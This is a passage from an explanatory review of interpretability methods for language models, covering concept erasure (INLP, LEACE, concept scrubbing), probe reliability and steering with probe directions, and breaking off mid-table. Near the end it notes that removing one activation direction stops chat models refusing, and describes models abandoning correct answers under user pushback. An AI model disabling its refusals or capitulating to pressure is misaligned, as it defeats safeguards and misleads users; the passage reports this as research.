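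Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried two newer erasure methods that remove only one direction per class. With these methods, removing each of the three properties did more damage than its random control. They couldn't obtain the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so the finding about phrase boundaries still rests on the original experiment. That finding is less exposed to this problem than the others because INLP removed only 36 and 22 directions there.

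### BERT as a pipeline

Elazar and colleagues also used erasure to re-examine a well-known account of BERT's layers. Before neural networks became standard, many language-processing systems were pipelines in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same person. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the same order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that language models reproduce a classic linguistic pipeline, and partially confirms this view with a geometric analysis of activations.

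Tenney and colleagues trained probes on eight labelling tasks and summarised each task in two ways. In one, the probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights itself, so that the average position of the weight showed which layers the probe had found most useful. In the other, they trained one probe on the input word vectors alone, another that could also use layer 1, another that could use layers 1 and 2, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

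expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ. Suppose a probe scores 60 on word vectors alone, 70 with one layer, 85 with two and 90 with three. The improvements are 10, 15 and 5, and the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×15 + 3×5)/30, or about 1.8.

By these measures, part of speech came earliest in BERT, followed by phrase structure, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues noted that this order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and relabelled it as a sports team only after labelling it as the thing being smoked.

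In the abstract, Tenney and colleagues call these layers the regions "responsible for each step". That is a causal claim, but both measures are based only on probes. They recognised this limit in the body of the paper, writing that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used".

Even if the order is read only as a description of where properties can be extracted, it depends on choices in the measurement. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings and then sorted the test examples by context length, the number of tokens a probe needs to give its answer. For several tasks, the expected layer tended to be higher when contexts were longer. When they compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range. But when the named entities spanned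 three to five tokens and the dependencies nine or more, the order reversed. A data set can therefore make dependencies look like a later stage because it contains many long ones. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven tasks. The data therefore rule out most orderings but do not support one fixed sequence.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, objected to the expected layer itself. Across the eight tasks, its correlation with the order of the classical pipeline is 0.933, compared with only 0.319 for the average position of the probe's learned weights. But the expected layer partly reflects how widely the improvements are spread. If all 24 layers of the larger BERT model helped equally, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though no layer had a special role. Most of the improvement for part of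 speech comes in the first few layers, which lowers the expected layer. The improvement for the more semantic tasks is spread thinly over the whole network, which moves the expected layer towards the middle. Every task gained the most from one of the first four layers, and six of the eight gained the most from layer 1. Niu and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a pipeline was "at best, inconclusive", and equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

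Elazar and colleagues erased a property at one layer of BERT, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured how much worse the model then predicted words than after random removal at the same layer. With the word visible, a probe could extract coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy. Erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell 41 points more than after random removal. This is nearly the opposite of the pipeline account, which puts it first. Named entities fitted that account better, since erasing them did much more harm in the last layers than in earlier ones, with a peak of 31 points, also at layer 11.

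When the words were masked, erasing coarse part of speech instead did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. So whether or not the word was visible, the layers from which a property was easiest to extract were a poor guide to the layers where BERT needed it. The two versions of the experiment removed different numbers of directions, and the researchers advise against comparing the sizes of their effects.

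Elazar and colleagues also go too far when they say that erasure reveals which layers are "actually responsible for processing properties". Erasing part of speech at layer 11 removes it from the residual stream no matter which layer wrote it there. BERT could work out a word's part of speech almost immediately and use it only at the end, much as the expertise of a model's conversation partner was decodable long before it had any effect. Later layers can also rebuild some of what an erasure removes, so a small effect from erasing a property at an early layer doesn't show that the property was unimportant there.

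To find out where BERT computes part of speech, a researcher would have to intervene on the layers' updates, for example by blocking what a single layer adds to the residual stream and checking whether a probe placed just after that layer does worse. For most words, there might be no layer that computes it. Tenney and colleagues found that their probe tagged 89% of words correctly from the input word vectors alone, before the first layer.

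## When an erasure test misleads

An erasure test can mislead in two ways. Erasing a property can destroy other information the model needs, so performance drops and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model used the property. The researcher can also wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it, when performance stays the same only because the erasure left some of the property behind. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a gentler erasure spares more of the other information but is also more likely to leave part of the property in place.

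### Erasing too much

In the toy network, INLP removed h₁ along with h₂ because h₁ predicted h₂ better than chance. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use unrelated features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the concept to be erased and another for the model's task. In the hard examples, the concept coordinate is +1 or −1 and the task coordinate has the same value. In the easy examples, the concept coordinate is +3 or −3 and the task coordinate is −1 or +1, respectively. A probe that reads only the concept coordinate classifies every example correctly, and the nearest example is 1 away from the boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates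 equally also does, but its nearest example is 1.41 away, so training selects it. Projecting out this diagonal direction moves the hard examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, (0, 0). A model that relied only on the task coordinate can no longer distinguish them, although it never used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues then ran INLP on classifiers that could not have used the concept, because it had only one value in their training data. One classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the chance level, and fell faster when length and label were more strongly correlated. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. When the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier had become more sensitive to sentence length than it was at the start by the time its accuracy began to drop.

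Elazar and colleagues' random control would probably miss this error, because removing a task feature does more harm than removing a random direction from a large activation. Their other control, which restores the property's label, is more likely to catch it because the label cannot restore the task feature.

The two newer methods that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried, mean projection and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), limit this damage. Both rest on a theorem that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in the paper introducing LEACE. A linear probe trained with any standard convex loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The researcher therefore doesn't need to train one probe after another, only to make the averages equal. Mean projection does this by taking, for each class, the difference between its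 average and the average of everything else, and projecting out these directions. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here E[x] is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that varies with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes everything a linear probe could learn about the property.

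If we use LEACE to erase h₂ from the toy network, the second coordinate becomes zero and the first becomes h₁ − 0.8h₂, where 0.8 is the covariance of the two. When h₁ is +1, the new value is 0.2 or 1.8, and when h₁ is −1, it is −0.2 or −1.8. The sign never changes, so the output stays the same, and the researcher correctly concludes that the network did not use h₂. But the erasure does not remove all information about h₂. The sign of the remaining number still matches h₂ on 90% of inputs, because h₁ does. A standard probe fails to detect this only because the number averages zero for both values of h₂.

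On BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got these results:

| Property | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE | INLP, labels restored | Mean projection, labels restored | LEACE, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74% | 79.49% | 86.82% | 87.06% | 96.75% | 96.58% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% | 65.39% | 70.96% | 92.23% | 96.81% | 96.83% |
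| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 86.87% | 90.18% | 96.56% | 96.80% | 96.79% |

The newer methods support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Fine part of speech also now matters more than dependency labels. Even between the two gentle methods, the size of the effect varies, and for dependency labels it is twice as large with mean projection as with LEACE. Restoring the labels brings accuracy to about 97%, so little else seems to have been lost. The conclusion rests mostly on this control, because removing 12 to 45 random directions from a 768-dimensional activation leaves accuracy at about 94%, and almost any targeted erasure will lower it further.

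### Erasing too little

Suppose a network stores a property twice, as coordinates a and b that are either both +1 or both −1. It outputs the sign of a + b, or a random sign if the sum is zero.

| Change to the activation | Sum when the property is +1 | Sum when the property is −1 | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 100% |
| Delete a | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| Delete b | +1 | −1 | 100% |
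| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Flip a | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Flip both | −2 | +2 | 0% |

A researcher who deletes a alone, or b alone, will find no effect and may conclude that the network ignores the deleted copy, although the network always adds both. An erasure fitted to the whole activation would remove both copies. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greater when the copies are in different places, such as at two tokens, and the researcher erases only one. Flipping a reveals its role because the false value in a cancels the true value in b.

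A property can also survive a linear erasure if the network encodes it non-linearly. Let an activation be (u, v), where u and v are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the property be whether u and v match. The average activation is (0, 0) in both cases, so a linear probe does no better than chance and LEACE changes nothing. But a later MLP can multiply u by v and recover the property perfectly. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, saw something similar in a network trained to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the board. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt board still contained that information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every non-linear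 function from recovering a property without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

Elazar and colleagues measured how much of an erased property later layers of BERT can rebuild. They erased coarse part of speech at one layer and trained new probes on every layer after it. When BERT could see the word, erasing at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.72 to 12.69 points, while erasing in the rest of the network lowered it by 16.57 to 46.39 points. The word's identity probably survives the erasure, so a later layer can work out the tag again. On masked words, part of speech was harder to recover after an early erasure. When they erased it at the second layer, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag.

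Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test of word prediction with LEACE, which lowered the rank of the activations by 17, compared with 360 for INLP. Erasing part of speech did little harm to prediction until layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11. They concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But at layer 11 of 12, BERT has almost no layers left to rebuild what it lost, so the same result could arise if it used part of speech throughout.

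Later layers can rebuild an erased property, so Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the erased activations to the next layer, fit LEACE again there, and so on to the last layer. For LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B, an open model built for research, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would score using only the frequency of each token. Losing part of speech alone seems unlikely to do that much harm, so some of the damage is probably collateral. An older method produced even larger losses, and Belrose and colleagues note that they would have "overestimated" the effect had they used only that method. LEACE may also overestimate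 the effect, though by less.

### A case where the answer was known

Nobody knows in advance whether BERT's word prediction should depend on phrase boundaries. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a task where two known properties determine the answer. Each example replaces a noun phrase with a more general, more specific or unrelated one, and the model judges whether the new sentence follows from the old. "A dog barked" implies "an animal barked", but "no dog barked" does not imply "no animal barked". The two properties are how the phrases are related and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

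The model with the most thorough training on such inferences could be expected to suffer when either property disappeared. For a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that started at 79.79%, INLP gave these results:

| Erased property | Change in probe accuracy | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | −40.35 points | +0.06 points |
| Direction of the context | −46.22 points | −0.09 points |
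| Both together | −43.95 points | +0.32 points |
| The correct answer itself | −37.49 points | −1.57 points |

In the last row, a linear probe could identify the correct answer only about 41% of the time after the erasure, yet the model's own classifier, reading the same activation, was still right about 78% of the time. The activation therefore still contained the answer, and the probe's low accuracy did not show that the erasure was complete. In another version of the model, erasing the correct answer did cause a drop of 16.53 points, so the problem did not occur in every version.

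Rozanova and colleagues blame redundancy, together with the small number of directions INLP removes when a property has only two or three values. They discount non-linear information because the final classification layer is linear, but this reasoning holds only if nothing non-linear comes between the erased activation and that layer.

They also tried the opposite, keeping only the directions the probes had found and discarding the rest. Keeping the directions for the correct answer, for both properties together, or for the relation between the phrases raised task accuracy much faster than keeping random directions. The directions for context did not clearly beat random ones. The random control was noisy, since as few as three random directions could sometimes match the full activation, while other random choices did far worse.

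### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Besides being selective, an erasure should be complete, leaving nothing of the target property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures both completeness and selectivity. BERT had to choose a singular or plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb masked. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to leave unchanged was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

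They trained separate validation probes for the two properties, on examples in which the properties did not correlate. A complete erasure should make the probe for the subject's number give singular and plural equal probabilities. If it instead gives 80% and 20%, the total variation distance from an even split is 0.3, and completeness is 1 minus twice that distance, or 0.4. For an intervention that changes singular to plural, completeness measures how close the probe's probability for "plural" is to 1. Selectivity is 1 if the other probe's output does not change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either is low.

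These are the scores at BERT's last layer, using each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the number by removing a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across INLP's boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nudges the activation until a non-linear probe changes its answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

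AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the gap between them comes from replacing the property instead of removing it. AlterRep had the largest effect on BERT, reducing its accuracy on verb choice from 98.62% to near zero at most settings, as flipping both copies does in the toy case. No method was reliable at every layer. Methods like FGSM did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

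INLP and RLACE may score low on completeness partly because of the validation probes used to measure it. The probes were not trained on erased activations, and ordinary English provides no examples of them, since its subjects are either singular or plural. Canby and colleagues think the problem is the idea of a "nullified" activation, more than any particular way of producing one. If so, a model's behaviour after an erasure is also hard to interpret, because such activations did not occur in its training either.

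### Removing a concept from the training data

In chess, another way to measure a concept's importance is to see how many games a program loses without it. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with the neural network that evaluates positions for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They retrained the network without any position in which a concept occurred, instead of erasing the concept from the activations. Each resulting program then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data.

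A program that never saw positions in which only one side had a queen was 31.6 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) weaker than the unrestricted program, scoring about 45.5% against it. The loss was 21.7 points when the missing positions were those in which only one side had a pair of bishops, and 10.0 points when only one side had a pair of knights. As a control, the researchers removed positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, which should be irrelevant, and the loss was 1.8 points, within the margin of error.

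Probes could decode the bishop pair and the knight pair from the original network almost equally well, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss was between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the type of probe. Using the drop in probe accuracy from the original to the restricted network instead raised the correlation to between 0.83 and 0.92. With six concepts, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the correlations based on the drop in accuracy are significant.

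Retraining avoids unnatural activations, but it measures what a network loses by never learning a concept, whereas erasure measures what a trained network loses when the concept is removed. A retrained network can also compensate, as when the one trained without examples of a knight-pair advantage came to overvalue the second knight. Pálsson and Björnsson add that discarding positions may have removed other useful concepts that tend to occur with the tested one.

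### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head each, on balanced strings of brackets such as ([{}]). The task is simple enough that they could compute every relevant variable. In the basic version there were 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model needs information about the top of the stack, which is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Two other variables describe the same structure. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

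Probes could read both depth and distance, with correlations between predicted and true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. On strings longer or more deeply nested than those used for training, the correlations fell to between 0.18 and 0.38. The models closed brackets correctly at least 98.2% of the time when the matching opener was ten or more positions back.

The researchers then erased the directions the probes had found. Removing depth caused no loss of accuracy in four harder versions of the task, which had up to 40 kinds of bracket and nesting up to 18 deep. For distance, they removed subspaces of different sizes from the basic model's 64-dimensional activations and compared the loss with that from removing random subspaces.

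| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more harm at every size, so by the rule from amnesic probing there is no evidence that the model uses distance. But the test is weak for distance, because the probe predicted absolute distances worse than always guessing the average would. Removing its directions may therefore not have removed much of the variable. The test is stronger for depth, since probes explained between 71% and 89% of its variation in the harder versions.

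Cutting an attention connection had a very different effect. At a closing bracket, the second layer gives between 98% and 99.7% of its attention to the matching opener. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection by setting its score to minus infinity before the network turned scores into shares, accuracy on long-distance pairs in the harder versions fell by 0.967, from nearly 1. Blocking a random connection instead lowered it by 0.014.

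So the model needs that connection, but depth and distance might still help decide where it points. A transformer sets its attention by comparing a query vector, computed from the attending token, with key vectors, computed from the tokens it could attend to. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. They concluded that the directions take part in routing attention, although erasing them from the residual stream had almost no effect. Without a control that removes random directions from the queries and keys, the drop doesn't show that these particular directions matter, since removing 8 random directions from the residual stream had already lowered accuracy by 0.485.

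The conflict is probably due in part to timing. The probes read activations from the final block, after attention has already fetched the opener. If the erasure happens there too, it comes too late to change where the attention goes. The erasure test also understated the importance of the top of the stack, which the model needs to close a bracket. A probe recovered it from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but erasing the probe's direction did far less harm than cutting the connection. Because the test barely detects a variable the model certainly needs, its finding that depth is unused can't be trusted.

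The models also differed in which layers they used. One model, trained from a different random starting point, learned the task as well as the others but used the first layer's attention instead of the second's. In a companion task on matching verbs to subjects, cutting the second layer's connection between verb and subject reduced three of four models to chance. The fourth carried part of the information through the first layer and failed only when the researchers cut the connection in both layers.

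## Directions that read a concept and directions that change it

Erasure removes the directions a probe has found, while steering adds a direction to the activations during a run to push the model's behaviour towards a concept. Researchers often reuse a probe's weights for steering, assuming that the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one to push along. That assumption can fail even when the network uses the concept. A probe has to separate the concept from everything else that varies in the activations, and it can do so by putting weight on coordinates that the concept doesn't affect.

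### A probe that subtracts noise

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first averages 1 higher when a concept is present than when it is absent, and the second has the same average in both cases, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group of examples, with and without the concept, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. The coordinates behave like two microphones that pick up mostly the same background noise, but only the first also picks up the speaker.

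A probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe that uses only the second coordinate does no better than chance. But the second coordinate is a good measure of the noise in the first, so subtracting it makes the concept easier to detect. When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe is Fisher's discriminant:

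w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here w is proportional to (1, −0.9). The score h₁ − 0.9h₂ still differs by 1 between the classes on average, but its variance is only 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

The concept has no effect on the second coordinate, although someone who looked only at these weights might think it lowers that coordinate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) draws on a result that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for brain-imaging data. The result distinguishes a probe's filter, the weights that extract a signal, from its pattern, the direction in which the activations change with that signal. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern. In the example, Σw = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points the same way as Δμ. The result uses the covariance of all the activations, with both classes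 pooled, but for Fisher's discriminant this changes only the length of the pattern.

If the researcher steers with the filter, a push of length 1 along w raises h₁ by 0.74 and lowers h₂ by 0.67. If the output depends only on h₁, a push of the same length along the mean difference has a third more effect. The push along w also moves h₁ and h₂ in opposite directions, although they normally rise and fall together, and it may disturb whatever later layers do with h₂.

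But the mean difference isn't always the better choice. If later layers compute h₁ − 0.9h₂, a push of length 1 along the filter changes that quantity by 1.35, compared with 1 for the mean difference. The activations are the same whichever quantity later layers compute, so analyzing them can't show which direction steers better. The researcher has to steer with both and compare the results.

### Probing and steering at an equal side effect

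Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison in three language models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a series of directions running from the filter to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the direction depend less on the covariance. In the two-coordinate example, the series looks like this:

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
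|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

The real activations had several thousand coordinates, more than the number of examples, so Σ had no inverse and λ could not be zero. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1000τ, where τ is the average variance per coordinate, and then tried the mean difference itself.

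The concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with 2,000 Yelp reviews. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out examples. To score it for steering, they added it to the residual stream and measured how much more likely the model became to give the true answer than the most likely false one, or to continue a review with a positive word than a negative one.

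Almost any direction changes behaviour if the model is steered along it strongly enough, so for each model and concept they compared directions at the strengths that produced the same small side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering, on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

At the main layer of each model, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference. Its cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along the mean difference.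 Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering curves by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Their predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 or more in all six combinations of model and concept.

They repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering with the mean difference had almost no effect. They counted every direction within one standard error of the best as one of the best, so the ranges of steering and probing directions could overlap, but in 55 combinations they did not. The 60 combinations are weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments would be, because they come from three models and two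 data sets.

The best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

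The effects of the two directions were also closer for a third concept, whether a model could answer a question. Steering towards "unknown" should make a model admit that it doesn't know. On wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the rate of admissions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18.

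Sadeghi and Becker list several limits of their study. They measured how far steering shifted the balance between answers, which need not change the answer a model gives. They measured the side effect only on the next word of neutral sentences, so two directions with the same side effect might still disrupt the task to different degrees. Their truthfulness directions came from the same benchmark they used for testing. They computed every direction from a formula, and training a probe may produce a different direction.

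### When no direction steers

A researcher whose probe direction steers badly can try others, but even if they all fail, the signal may still contribute to the behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a case where it would be unsafe to rule this out.

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of about 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe on the last token of each wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. That is a weak signal, since always guessing "other error" would score 66.7%, and the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. The balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, is 62.3%, though the abstract gives it as 71.6%.

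Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions. These included mean differences, the probe's weights, combinations of up to five directions, pushes at several layers at once, and directions computed from the end of the prompt. None reliably improved accuracy. Pushing away from the detected type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Pushing every answer from incorrect towards correct, along the direction the error types shared, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same code steered refusal, so a programming error is unlikely. The 29 failures are weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would be, because the configurations shared questions and many of the directions were similar. Each test also had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points.

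Liu's erasure result makes it less likely that the overthinking signal is merely correlated with the model's reasoning. Projecting the overthinking direction out of layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 answers and spoiling 177. Removing a random direction instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points, averaged over ten such directions. (Liu's abstract calls the method LEACE, but the experiment projected out only the mean difference.) Removing a merely correlated direction should have done no more harm than removing a random one.

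The effect of the erasure doesn't show that the model represents overthinking and acts on it. Liu estimates that about 88% of the direction is shared with the general direction from incorrect to correct answers, so the erasure could have damaged information that the model needs for any medical question. Liu accepts that the data can't separate these explanations. The harm is also modest. When Liu adjusted the direction for the covariance of the activations before removing it, accuracy fell by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

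If the direction carries several kinds of information, a fixed push would disturb all of them, which would explain why both adding and removing it did more harm than good. Timing may matter too. A probe at the end of the prompt scored 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so most of the signal appeared only as the model wrote its answer. The original probe had read the last token, after the model had already made the mistake. Liu also trained a small non-linear network to adjust the activations, and it did better than any fixed push, gaining 2.8 points (140 answers corrected and 104 spoiled).

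Steering can fail even when the labels are exact and the model is tiny. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine some of six numbers to reach a target, writing down each step and backtracking from dead ends. At every step, a program can check whether the target is still reachable. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

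Nwadike and colleagues steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors they had optimised to make the correct answer more likely. When they steered the attention heads on 256 test problems, no setting corrected more than five answers. The best mean-difference setting corrected five answers and made four correct ones wrong, and the best optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. Steering all 22 heads with the probe weights corrected three and made seven wrong. Steering did change how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked.

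One plausible explanation is that the direction encodes whether the model is on track but not what it should do next. Suppose the model has multiplied 6 by 75 and can no longer reach 425 without backtracking. Adding the "on track" direction might make the activation look like one from a promising state, but the numbers in the text would stay the same. Refusal may be easier to steer because refusing takes no further calculation.

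### Taking a truth probe apart

The steering experiments treat a direction as a single unit, but a direction can combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested which parts of its truth probe Gemma-2-9B-Instruct used. In the experiment, the model judged factual statements true or false under instructions to answer deceptively, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

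If the probe's weights are w, and feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ on a given input, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The researchers measured how closely a feature matched the probe by the size of w·dᵢ, which ignores how strongly the feature fires. The shared features ranked high both on this measure and on the model's sensitivity to them. Removing them flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe measure and 1% for random features.

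The 27% comes from removing 54 features. The effect rose to 31% with 96 features and then dropped to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. For a fairer comparison, the researchers removed 16 features at a time and averaged over five random seeds:

| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 40% |
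| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive for the model's answer | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed: removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

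Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, although the paper's title could suggest that the model ignores what the probe detects. It would be a mistake, however, to read the features most aligned with the probe as a list of causes. Taking into account how strongly each feature fires gave a much better list, which still relied on the probe. This resembles converting a filter to its pattern, where the weights become informative only in combination with how the activations vary.

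The direction also did not control honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal mainly made the model more likely to answer "False".

The same paper shows that probes with similar accuracy can weight features very differently. The researchers also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights, and all of them scored between 98% and 100% on the training data. They then compared each probe's 30 most heavily weighted features with those of the unpenalised probe, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.62 with a mild penalty, 0.43 with a stronger one and 0.07 with the strongest. A researcher who named "the features the probe relies on" could therefore give almost entirely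 different answers depending on which of these probes they used. All of these findings come from one model, one layer and one task.

### When a readable direction does steer

Some readable directions also change behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from the activations of chat models stops them from refusing requests. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, suggest that whether a direction changes behaviour depends on the strength of the probe. They asked eight language models trivia questions and then objected to the answers, for instance by writing "Are you certain about that?" Their candidate direction was the mean difference between a model's activations when it abandoned a correct answer and when it kept it, computed within the same question to rule out question difficulty as an explanation.

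Before collecting any data, they decided that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to count as usable. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters reached this, and all three larger ones did. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often each gave up a correct answer:

| Model | AUROC | Answers abandoned before removal | Change after removal (95% interval) |
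|---|---|---|---|
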